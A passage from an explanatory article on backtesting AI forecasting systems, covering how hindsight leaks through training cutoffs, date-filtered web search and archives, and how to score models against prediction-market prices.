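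The date itself can also change a model's output. Eliseev and Seleznev tried a range of future dates and found mostly small differences, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that certain dates lowered Llama models' scores on ordinary benchmarks by at least ten percentage points, and that 11–52% of their answers under those dates contained refusals or objections to the date. A tester should therefore count refusals separately and try several fake dates. A model could still pass the test when its backtest is contaminated, because the same later knowledge could affect both sets of forecasts equally.

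Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons a model gives. Their software splits an explanation into separate claims and searches for the earliest date on which each was public. A claim is a leak if that date is after the forecast date. The software also estimates how much each claim contributed to the prediction, using its Shapley value, φ. This is the average change in the prediction score from adding the claim, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is

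Σ |φ|ℓ ÷ Σ |φ|,

where ℓ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other. Suppose an explanation has three claims with Shapley values of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, and only the first is a leak. The leakage rate is 0.10/0.20, or 50%, although only one claim in three leaked.

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on three models. When the models were only instructed to respect the date, the leakage rate was 1.0–5.2% on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs and 0.2–0.6% on 827 questions that had resolved after the cutoffs. The training data couldn't contain the answers to the later questions, so the measure produces few false positives.

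TimeSPEC, a forecasting system from the same paper, uses these checks to remove leaks. It searches for information from before the forecast date, drafts a forecast, checks each claim and searches again if any claim fails. It then makes the final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed. On the older questions, date-filtered search without the checks had leakage rates of 4.7–13.1%, partly because search itself introduces leaks. TimeSPEC reduced these rates to 0.8–1.8%, while Brier scores got worse by only 0.003–0.015.

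TimeSPEC can remove a leaked claim from the explanation, but the model that makes the final forecast still has the leaked knowledge. For Kimi-K2.5 without search, adding a round of self-checking reduced the leakage rate from 2.7% to 1.7% and did not change accuracy. The removed claims may not have helped the forecasts, or the model may have kept using the knowledge without mentioning it. Li and colleagues' results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. Although a high leakage rate is a good reason to reject a backtest, a low rate is only weak evidence that leaked knowledge didn't affect the probabilities.

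### Training only on text from before a date

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text that existed by the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models trained from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Fine-tuning examples also have to stay within the cutoff.

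These models are much less capable than ordinary ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger series with up to 4 billion parameters. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of about the same size with no date limit. ChronoGPT, an earlier date-limited model, averaged 48.9%. The new model almost matched Gemma on a test of everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but was far behind on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scale. Even a date-limited model that matched Gemma-3-4B would be much less capable than the systems people want to rank.

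A date-limited model's score measures only its own ability, so the model can't replace a commercial system in a backtest. It can, however, help estimate how much hindsight affects a task. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing it with an unrestricted model of similar size, although any difference will also reflect the date-limited model's weaker general ability. When He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, used news to predict the next day's share returns, their date-limited model did about as well as leading unrestricted ones. They concluded that hindsight made only a modest difference in that task and that the size of the effect depends on the model and the application. This result can't be extended to questions about elections or wars, whose outcomes are much easier to remember than one day's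 share returns.

### The advantage of a later cutoff

Even if no model has seen any outcomes, a model with a training cutoff six months later has six more months of background information. *Re-Search* lists cutoffs of January 2025 for Gemma-4-31B and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. If both forecast on 1 October 2025 without search, Gemma lacks the previous eight months of news and GPT-5.4 lacks only the previous month. An ideal forecaster could only gain from the extra information, but it is less clear how much real models gain.

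The best-known evidence comes from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from news. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested then-current models on 31,510 of these questions, about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones. GPT-4, whose training cutoff was April 2023, scored 66.8% on multiple-choice questions about 2022 and 51.6% on those about 2024.

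Part of this decline occurred because the earlier questions were about events in the training data, so the models could remember the answers instead of forecasting them. GPT-4's accuracy fell faster after its cutoff than before on multiple-choice questions but more slowly on true-or-false ones. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two models below 50% on true-or-false questions. Most models declined even when they could read the article containing the answer, so missing news can't be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues blame outdated internal representations of language and the world, but questions that became harder over the years would have the same effect.

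Li, Li and Cong's more recent study, Resolved Market Forecasting, found no such decline. It tested six models without search on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The four Claude models did slightly better on newer questions, with Brier scores of 0.183–0.192 on those that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 and 0.196–0.220 on those from 2024 or earlier. The score for newer questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195 as the buffer around the cutoff varied from 0 to 360 days.

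However, the study doesn't measure how accuracy changes with time since the cutoff. Li, Li and Cong acknowledge that they treated all the newer questions alike, whether they resolved weeks or months after the cutoff. They also used one boundary, 30 June 2025, for every model, although three of the four Claude models have later listed cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6's listed cutoff of January 2026 is later than its listed release of December 2025, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

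The study's more informative comparison is between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, which has a cutoff five months later. Nearly all the newer questions resolved after both cutoffs. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse. The two versions differ in more than their training dates, so the extra months may have helped, but not enough to put the newer model ahead. A model may also remember recent events badly. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong memories of related facts pushed forecasts further from market prices than missing memories did.

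### Three ways to handle different cutoffs

The tester can give every model the same news articles, covering the period from the earliest cutoff to the forecast date. This narrows the difference in the models' background knowledge but is unlikely to remove it. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, recent articles improved accuracy, but it still declined over time. Articles from before Llama-3-8B's cutoff could make its forecasts worse than having no articles. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news improved forecasts in some subject areas and harmed them in others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. A tester who supplies news should therefore also report scores without it.

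Another approach is to use only questions with forecast dates after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. This keeps known outcomes out of every model's training data and gives all the models the same questions, but they still differ in background knowledge. In the example above, Gemma's training data would still end seven months before GPT-5.4's. Adding one new model can also disqualify most of the existing questions. The cutoffs in *HindsightBench* span 22 months, so the model with the earliest cutoff would face only questions from at least 22 months after its training data ended.

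Reporting the gap between each model's cutoff and the forecast date doesn't require dropping any questions. Readers can then see, for example, that one model was forecasting one month after its cutoff and another eight months after. They can't tell from the gap how much to adjust the scores, and the evidence from Daily Oracle and Resolved Market Forecasting is too mixed to justify a fixed correction.

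When models have different training cutoffs, a tester can match either the forecast date or the gap between cutoff and forecast date, but not both. Matching the gap would mean Gemma forecasting on 1 March 2025 and GPT-5.4 on 1 October, so the two would face different events, which might not be equally hard. Someone choosing a system to use now should match the forecast date and let the newer model keep its advantage, since that advantage is real. A developer who wants to compare the models' reasoning should also give them the same news and repeat the test at several forecast dates. If the newer model's lead grows as the older one's training data ages, at least part of that lead probably comes from more recent background knowledge.

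## Keeping later information out of search

Even if a model's training data ends before the forecast date, search can leak outcomes into a backtest, because the live web now includes reports of what happened. Testers have usually relied on the search engine's date filter to prevent this. On Google, for example, adding "before:2021-11-11" to a query should limit the results to pages from before that day.

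### An audit of two date filters

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters work. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They then collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened, and did the same with DuckDuckGo. The model gpt-oss-120b rated each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the cutoff) to 4 (reveals the answer). A rating of 3 means the page contains a major clue, such as a decisive fact about one part of the question.

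| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model's ratings matched theirs exactly 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as the same), and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings. Leaks were more common for older questions, whose pages have had longer to change. For cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

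El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of the Google pages and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. The questions opened after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak, major or full leaks (2–4) | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major or full leaks (3–4) | 4.8 | 0.108 |
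| Full leaks only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 |

When given clean pages, the model did little better than a constant 50% forecast, but its Brier score fell by more than half when it was given strongly leaking pages. The score was slightly worse when the model saw only the pages that revealed the answer, which El Lahib and colleagues attribute to the lack of other pages to corroborate them.

The expected improvement across a whole backtest is smaller than 0.134, because all 93 questions in the experiment had at least one page that revealed the answer. If 41% of questions have such a page and the rest gain nothing, the average improvement is 0.41 × 0.134, or about 0.055. Even that assumes the agent finds the leaking pages among the clean ones, which the experiment didn't test. On the other hand, the prompt told the model that the question's criteria had "not yet been satisfied", which may have led it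 to discount some leaks. El Lahib and colleagues also point out that the same model rated the pages and made the forecasts. If it misread a page, it could make the same mistake twice, so the ratings may match its forecasts better than they would match another model's.

### How later information gets past the filter

The simplest of the four mechanisms the audit identified is that someone updates an old page. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a database of missile tests that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023.

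For the same question, the search also returned an article from 2016. Its main text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Websites add such lists automatically, so a page can leak an outcome even if nobody has edited the article.

Some testers also check the date listed on a page, but this date can be wrong. For a question from November 2021 on whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page supposedly last updated in 2020, with text about Finland having joined in 2023.

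The last mechanism is a page revealing the answer through what it omits. For a question from October 2021 on whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was "no". This kind of leak is hard to screen for because no sentence on the page states the outcome.

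Agents can also see an answer in the search results without opening a page. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tried the date filter of another search engine, Brave, in a simulation set on 30 January 2026. When the agent searched for the favorites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, Brave returned a fan-written page dated 9 January. The page's preview text named all three medalists in the 8 February race.

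### Search rankings that reflect later events

A search engine can leak later information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. Suppose eight little-known politicians compete to lead a party. A year later, people have linked to and clicked on the winner's old profiles far more than the others', so a search engine may rank those profiles first. An agent that treats a high ranking as a sign of a strong candidate will then raise the winner's probability. Checking the pages one by one can't reveal this leak, because it comes from the order of the results.

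Later information can affect search results even when the archive is frozen. Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's benchmark of past questions, uses a search tool called RetroSearch, which takes its ranking from a live Google search and then drops the pages that aren't in the archive, according to Wang and colleagues. Its developers acknowledge that the ranking could leak later information. This leak would be difficult to measure because the tester would need to know how Google would have ranked the pages on the forecast date.

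The solution is to rank documents using only information from before the forecast date. In FABench, the benchmark with the question on UK growth, Wang and colleagues rank archived pages on keywords and calculate all word frequencies from documents published before that date. Goel and colleagues match documents by meaning, using a model that finished training in mid-2025, several months before their test period. Later documents also have to be removed before the ranking. If they are removed afterward, a search for ten results may return only three, and the agent could guess from the gap that something newsworthy happened after the forecast date.

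### Frozen archives

The safest source of documents is a store that the tester collected before the outcome was known. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with a separate collection for each question. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company's agents research a question while it is still open, typically collecting 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses. The company stores the pages, and forecasting agents later search them offline.

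Other benchmarks use one large archive for all their questions. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on resolved Polymarket questions, using an archive built from the discussion site Reddit. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents forecast each event on several dates. FutureSim replays the news one day at a time, and agents decide when to update their forecasts. Forecast-Dojo, FutureSim and FABench take their news from CC-News, a collection of news pages that the organization Common Crawl saves continuously.

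| Benchmark | Documents | Date that controls access | Ranking of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Thousands of web pages per question | Crawl date | Live Google search |
| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Time of posting | Similarity of meaning |
| FutureSim | 7.4 million news articles | Publication date | Meaning and keywords |
| Forecast-Dojo | 18.8 million news articles | Date in the page's metadata, or crawl date if missing | Similarity of meaning |
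| FABench's archive | 20.1 million news pages, 684 Wikipedia articles | Date of capture or revision | Keywords |

An archive that controls access by publication date can leak later information. If a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March, updates it on 8 March, and Common Crawl saves it on 10 March, an agent forecasting on 2 March will see the text saved on 10 March. Google's filter also fails on updated pages, though the gap is usually longer there. Controlling access by capture date prevents this, but it hides some articles for a few days after they are published.

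Even then, the choice of documents can reveal a little about what happened after the forecast date. Hindcast leaves out Reddit posts with a voting score below five. A post written the day before the forecast date may have got its votes afterwards, perhaps because its prediction came true.

An agent with general computer access also needs a sandbox, a closed environment that it can't leave. Goel and colleagues let agents run commands and read files, so they block all web access except the connection to the model. They also hide every folder of articles dated after the simulated day.

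The main drawback of a frozen archive is that it leaves out some evidence. Bosse et al. (2025) found that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents using the live web on Deep Research Bench, a set of 89 research tasks. But people had already worked out the answers to those tasks, so the result may not apply to forecasting. An archive of general news can also lack the company and regulatory pages that many questions depend on.

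Bench to the Future avoids some of these gaps by collecting pages for each question, but FutureSearch has to do that before the question resolves, so it can't later test a new model on a question it never archived. The question set also changes. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,907 questions for the third edition, while FutureSearch's leaderboard now has 2,386. The best score there is 0.116, which combines Brier scores on yes-or-no questions with ranked probability scores on numerical ones. A comparison with an older score should use only the questions that both versions share.

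Forecasting on several dates gives testers a simple check on whether an archive leaks later information. In Forecast-Dojo, the average Brier score of 12 models with research tools improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (These scores can go up to 2 because most of the questions have several options.) Without tools, scores stayed near 0.77 throughout. If the archive had revealed outcomes on every date, the early forecasts should have been about as good as the late ones. The check is rough, since an archive that leaked only a few days of later information would produce a similar improvement.

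### Hindcast and the choice of questions

Ye and colleagues ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Hindcast's 216 markets. Each model forecast every market five times without search and five times with access to the Reddit archive.

| Model | Brier score without search | With the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
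| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |

The archive improved the scores of eight of the nine models, and the average improvement across all nine was 0.031. But the way Ye and colleagues chose the markets makes search look more useful than it would be on ordinary questions. They started with 3,427 resolved markets. For each one, Qwen3-32B searched the archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the true outcome. Only markets with strong support were eligible for the test.

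The rule excludes markets that Reddit never discussed, which is reasonable, but it also excludes markets where Reddit discussions favored the wrong answer. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which those were. If an archive favors the correct answer on 70 of 100 questions and the wrong one on the other 30, the rule would remove those 30.

| Probability given to the side the archive favors | Brier score on all 100 questions | On the 70 questions kept |
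|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

The forecaster who gives 70%, which is exactly the right probability, does better across all the questions, but the one who believes everything in the archive gets a perfect score on the selected questions. The selection therefore makes search look more useful than it is and rewards overconfidence. It could also favor Qwen3-32B, which was used to read the archive and determine which markets qualified, and whose score improved by the largest proportion (23%).

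Ye and colleagues then balanced the outcomes so that about half the selected markets resolved "yes". In the original pool, 83% had resolved "no". A forecaster who sensibly gave every market a 17% chance would score 0.14 on the original pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%.

Search still made forecasts worse on some subjects, despite the favorable selection. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart, and nearly all of those resolved "no". Without search, the models usually gave the right answer. With the archive, they treated enthusiastic posts from fans as evidence for "yes". Across eight models, search led to a net loss of 31 correct answers on entertainment questions and a net gain of 16 on sports questions.

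A fairer rule would require the archive to contain enough evidence for an informed forecast, regardless of which side the evidence supports. Forecast-Dojo has a rule roughly like this. Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested on it. This is better evidence that search helps, but it is still weak evidence about questions that the news barely covers.

### Screening live search results

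Wang and colleagues add live search to FABench to try to recover what an archive misses, and they screen every page. Google's date filter only narrows down the candidates. Software then fetches the current version of each page and removes menus, advertisements and lists of related articles. A language model judges whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. The model is not given the question or the answer, and it can run its own searches if the timing is unclear.

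If any of the text is from after the forecast date, or its timing remains unclear, the screener withholds the whole page from the agent. The agent also never sees the search engine's previews, and hiding them would have prevented the Olympic leak. In the tests that used only live search, the screener withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed. Screening for all the benchmark's runs cost about $1,200.

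The eight models answered the 287 questions in four settings. The table shows Brier Index scores (higher is better) for five of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
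| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Average of all eight | 53.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 56.4 |

The archive setting is a useful control because all its documents date from before the forecast date, 1 July. It produced nearly four-fifths of the gain from using both sources, so leaks can't explain most of the benefit of search. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, screened web search scored 0.92 points higher than the archive (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77), which at this score level is a difference of about 0.008 in the Brier score.

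Some of that small advantage probably comes from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. On health questions, for example, the web led by 3.9 points, while on finance and economics the archive did at least as well. But the effect of leaks could be larger than 0.92 points, because the live web may no longer return some old articles that the archive has, and leaks could have offset that loss.

Wang and colleagues also had the screener review 3,087 pages a second time with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages, and only 14 pages (0.5%) passed the first but counted as leaks in the second. This measures the screener's consistency better than its accuracy, because the same model did both reviews and could miss the same leak twice.

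In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use what they call temporal masking. The test software adds an end date to every search, and the agent can't see or change it. As in FABench, a second model then screens the results without seeing the question or answer, but it follows a much stricter rule and drops any result that mentions an event, a schedule or even speculation about a date after the cutoff.

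A rule this strict removes much of what a forecaster would normally read, such as release schedules and analysts' predictions. In a comparison of four models, only 40–43% of the search results remained. One agent in the main test searched four times for the 2026 Hugo Award nominees and received one, two, zero and one results. The screener had removed a page from September 2025 because it mistakenly classified it as later than the April 2026 cutoff.

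In the comparison, the four models answered 300 past FutureX questions, with a cutoff on the day before each question resolved. On a 0–100 scale that weights harder question types more heavily, they scored 41–45 without search, 56–61 with both the date limit and the screener, and 72–73 with the date limit alone. Dropping the screener raised scores by 13–16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. Leaked outcomes probably account for much of the increase, but some of it must come from legitimate evidence that the screener removes.

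### Why the screener should not see the answer

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* instead gives the screener both the question and its known answer, which makes leaks easier to recognize. But the screener can also mistake a correct prediction for a leak. Wang and colleagues describe a case where it withheld a forecast of award nominations, even though the forecast was published two days before the nominations were announced.

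Such mistakes bias the evidence against the correct answer. Suppose each of 100 questions has one article with a prediction made before the forecast date, and 80 of the predictions are correct. An agent that gives each predicted outcome an 80% chance has a Brier score of 0.16. Now suppose the screener withholds half of the correct predictions because they match the answer, but none of the wrong ones.

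| Screener | Correct predictions left | Wrong predictions left | Share correct | Agent's Brier score where a prediction remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Sees the answer, withholds half the correct ones | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.24 |
| Doesn't see the answer, withholds half of each | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.16 |

The screener that doesn't see the answer withholds more articles, but the ones it leaves are as reliable as before screening. The screener that sees the answer makes a good source look unreliable, and an agent trained on the articles it leaves could learn to distrust accurate predictions.

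Showing the answer to a model is less risky if the model only audits search results afterwards, because the audit can't affect the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues gave their rating model the answer, which helped it find leaks. But in their forecasting experiment, its ratings also determined which pages counted as clean. If it mistook some correct predictions for leaks, the clean pages would have been less informative than they should have been. This could be one reason the clean pages improved the Brier score by only 0.002.

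### What a small leak rate means

Ma and colleagues checked 10,000 search results that had passed OracleProto's screener. A language model flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 of the others. A sample of that size could still miss a leak rate of up to about 0.3%, so the overall rate could be nearly 1.7%.

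A rate per result can make a leak look rarer than it is for the agent. If a share r of results leak and leaks are independent, the chance that an agent reading n results sees at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.0137, an agent that reads 50 results per question (n = 50) would see at least one leak on about half its questions. OracleProto's own agents could make at most four searches with five results each. In the four-model comparison, about seven results per forecast passed screening, which gives a 9% chance of at least one leak.

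The same screener can expose some agents to many more leaks than others. In FABench's tests with only live search, it reviewed about 250 pages per question for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 31 for Claude Opus 5.5, counting repeats. If it missed leaks at the rate found in the second review, DeepSeek would have received about 1.1 leaking pages per question and Claude 0.14. The difference probably didn't affect their comparison much, because DeepSeek gained 2.0 points more than Claude from the archive, which has no such leaks, and 2.3 points more from the screened web.

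Real leaks cluster on certain questions rather than occurring independently. Some outcomes get far more coverage than others, an updated page can turn up in several searches on the same question, and a list of related articles can appear on every page of a website. The Google audit shows this clustering. The 93 questions used for forecasting had an average of 2.6 pages each that revealed the answer. If that average applied to all the questions with such a page, about 1.1% of all pages would have revealed an answer. If those pages had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 66% of questions, but the audit found them on only 41%.

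When leaks cluster, they affect fewer questions, with more leaks in each. Suppose an agent reads 50 results on each of 100 questions and 1.37% of the results leak, for a total of about 69. If the leaks come in groups of five, they affect only about 14 questions, compared with about 50 if they are spread at random. A tester who knows only the rate per result can't tell how many questions are affected.

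That rate also doesn't measure whether the leaks matter, because Ma and colleagues' audit counts any fact from after the cutoff, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The audit also misses answers published within the date limit. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was 8 June, so agents could read anything dated up to 7 June, including a report on the race published that day. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and gave the right answer in all three attempts. Another version didn't search and was wrong every time.

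Testers should therefore report the share of questions on which each system received at least one relevant leak and the share on which it received the answer. They should also compare each system's scores on those questions with and without the leaking pages. *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports leaks by question for three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On about 3% of the questions, agents found the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and accuracy on those questions fell once the researchers blocked the site. When a forecasting benchmark publishes its resolved questions, testers need to block the pages that contain them too.

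Removing forecasts affected by leaks is a poor substitute for running them again. According to Ma and colleagues, the evaluation of AIA Forecaster used a model to flag leaks in finished forecasts and then dropped the flagged ones. This can change the mix of questions, since widely reported outcomes are more likely to leak, and it can leave each system with a different set. If the tester instead blocks the leaking pages and has every system answer the affected questions again, all the systems are still compared on the same questions.

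## Using the market price at the same moment as the reference

After fixing the leaks, the tester still needs a reference forecast to compare scores with. If a prediction market covers the question, its price is usually the best choice. A contract that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders can use anything public on the day they trade, so of the references that are easy to get, the market price on the forecast date is based on information closest to what the system had.

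A system that uses only public information has an expected Brier score of E[p(1 − p)] + E(r − p)², where p is the ideal forecast from that information and r is the system's own. If traders also know only what is public, the score of the price, m, has the same first term, which is the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove on that date. Subtracting the system's score from the price's score cancels this term and leaves the system's edge over the market:

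edge = E(m − p)² − E(r − p)².

The edge is positive if the system's forecasts are closer to the ideal forecasts than the price is, whatever the lead time. A price from another day wouldn't cancel the first term, because p would be different.

A skill score divides by the price's Brier score, so it still depends on the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcome. Suppose the squared distance from the ideal forecast averages 0.01 for the price and 0.02 for a system at every lead time. If the unavoidable uncertainty is 0.16 a month ahead, the Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.18, and the system's skill is −0.06. If the uncertainty is 0.02 on the last day, the scores are 0.03 and 0.04, and the skill is −0.33, even though the edge (the price's Brier score minus the system's) is −0.01 both times.

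### Thin trading, old prices and private knowledge

A thinly traded market can have an inaccurate price, especially soon after it opens. The 150 markets in TimeSeek each had at least $5,000 of trading. The median volume was $35,000 and the median market lasted 89 days, so a market typical in both respects would average about $390 of trading a day. Beating such a market's price is much easier than beating one on which traders have staked millions.

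The last price can also be out of date. If the last trade was on Monday at 40 cents and someone is now offering the contract at 30, the current probability is below 40%. Yang and colleagues therefore save the asking prices for "yes" and "no" as well as the last price. These can add up to more than $1, so they are rescaled to give a probability. For example, asking prices of 34 cents for "yes" and 70 cents for "no" imply a probability of 34/104, or about 33%, for "yes".

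ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from the day the organizers put together the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared this price with the one on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A system that forecasts on the due date could beat the older price just by reading ten days of news, so the tester should record the price at the moment the system finishes its research.

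Some traders may also know things that aren't public, which would make the price better than any forecast from public information. Lee and colleagues suggest that private information is one reason all ten of their models did worse than the price on politics and on financial markets. That's plausible, but the models could also have misread public evidence. When traders are likely to have private information, a system that scores worse than the price may still have made good use of everything it could find.

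### TimeSeek

Lee and colleagues took 30 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, in each of five categories: politics, sports, economics, science and technology, and finance. The models forecast each market when 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of its lifetime had passed. Across all models and two search settings, this made 15,000 forecasts. The models never received the market price. The table shows their skill relative to the price at the same moment, with search turned on.

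| Model | Pooled | Plain mean | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.068 | −0.181 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −0.214 | −0.347 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.252 | −0.382 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.267 | −0.384 | −0.003 | −0.071 | −0.314 | −0.621 | −0.909 |
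| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.312 | −0.390 | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Kimi-K2 | −0.367 | −0.488 | +0.011 | −0.113 | −0.601 | −0.912 | −0.823 |
| Trinity Large | −0.496 | −0.677 | −0.128 | −0.275 | −0.581 | −0.684 | −1.716 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.507 | −0.641 | −0.064 | −0.424 | −0.690 | −0.870 | −1.158 |
| Intellect-3 | −0.527 | −0.713 | −0.057 | −0.433 | −0.641 | −0.698 | −1.736 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.615 | −0.768 | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

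Four models beat the market price just after opening, and none did just before close. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, with a pooled skill of −0.068, but the plain mean of its five checkpoint scores is −0.181. The two differ because pooling weights each checkpoint by the price's Brier score there. Weights of about 31%, 23%, 20%, 16% and 10% reproduce all ten models' pooled scores to within 0.002. The plain mean gives the last checkpoint 20%, about double its pooled weight, which lowers Claude's mean because it scored −0.829 there. Trinity Large ranks ahead of DeepSeek on pooled skill but behind it on the plain mean.

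With the same weights, Claude's forecasts improved as the markets approached their close, but its skill dropped because the price improved faster. Between the first checkpoint and the last, Claude's Brier score fell by about 32% and the price's by about 69%. The drop also looks larger in skill than in Brier scores, where Claude trailed the price at the end by only about one and a half times as much as it had led at the start.

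Search improved every model's pooled skill, by 0.14 to 0.59. It helped most at the last checkpoint, where skill rose by 0.73 to 1.71, presumably because models without search had none of the recent news that traders had. At the first checkpoint, the effect ranged from −0.08 to +0.21, and GPT-5.2's skill fell from +0.125 without search to +0.085 with it. Search helped all ten models on economics and sports but made seven of them worse on politics.

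Models did best against the price when it was close to 50%. Claude's skill was +0.301 when the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, and −0.692 when it was below 10% or above 90%. The second figure is so low partly because the skill score's denominator is small at extreme prices.

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the early leads may not be reliable. Suppose the price's Brier score at the first checkpoint was 0.20 and the difference between a model's score and the price's had a standard deviation of 0.20 across markets. The standard error would then be 0.016. Claude's lead would be 0.033, about two standard errors, and GPT-5.2's would be 0.017, about one. Claude was also the best of ten models, and the best of ten tends to look better than it is. At the last checkpoint, all ten models scored worse than the price, and Claude's deficit would be about three standard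 errors on the same assumptions.

Leakage could also have exaggerated the early leads. Lee and colleagues used a date filter to keep later pages out of the search results, but such filters often fail. They also required markets to resolve after October 2025, the latest stated knowledge cutoff among the models, but allowed them to open earlier. The longest market in the set was open for 337 days, so if it resolved by the end of January 2026, it opened by the end of February 2025. A model with an October cutoff could have been trained on more than seven months of data from after the first forecast date, which the price on that date couldn't reflect. This could help explain why GPT-5.2 beat the early price even without search. It is less likely to explain Claude's lead, since one published list gives Claude's cutoff as April 2025.

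### A live test with the same pattern

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from Yang and colleagues, avoids both problems. Its questions also come from Kalshi. Each new forecast is made halfway between the previous one and the close, so an event 16 days away gets forecasts at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before the close.

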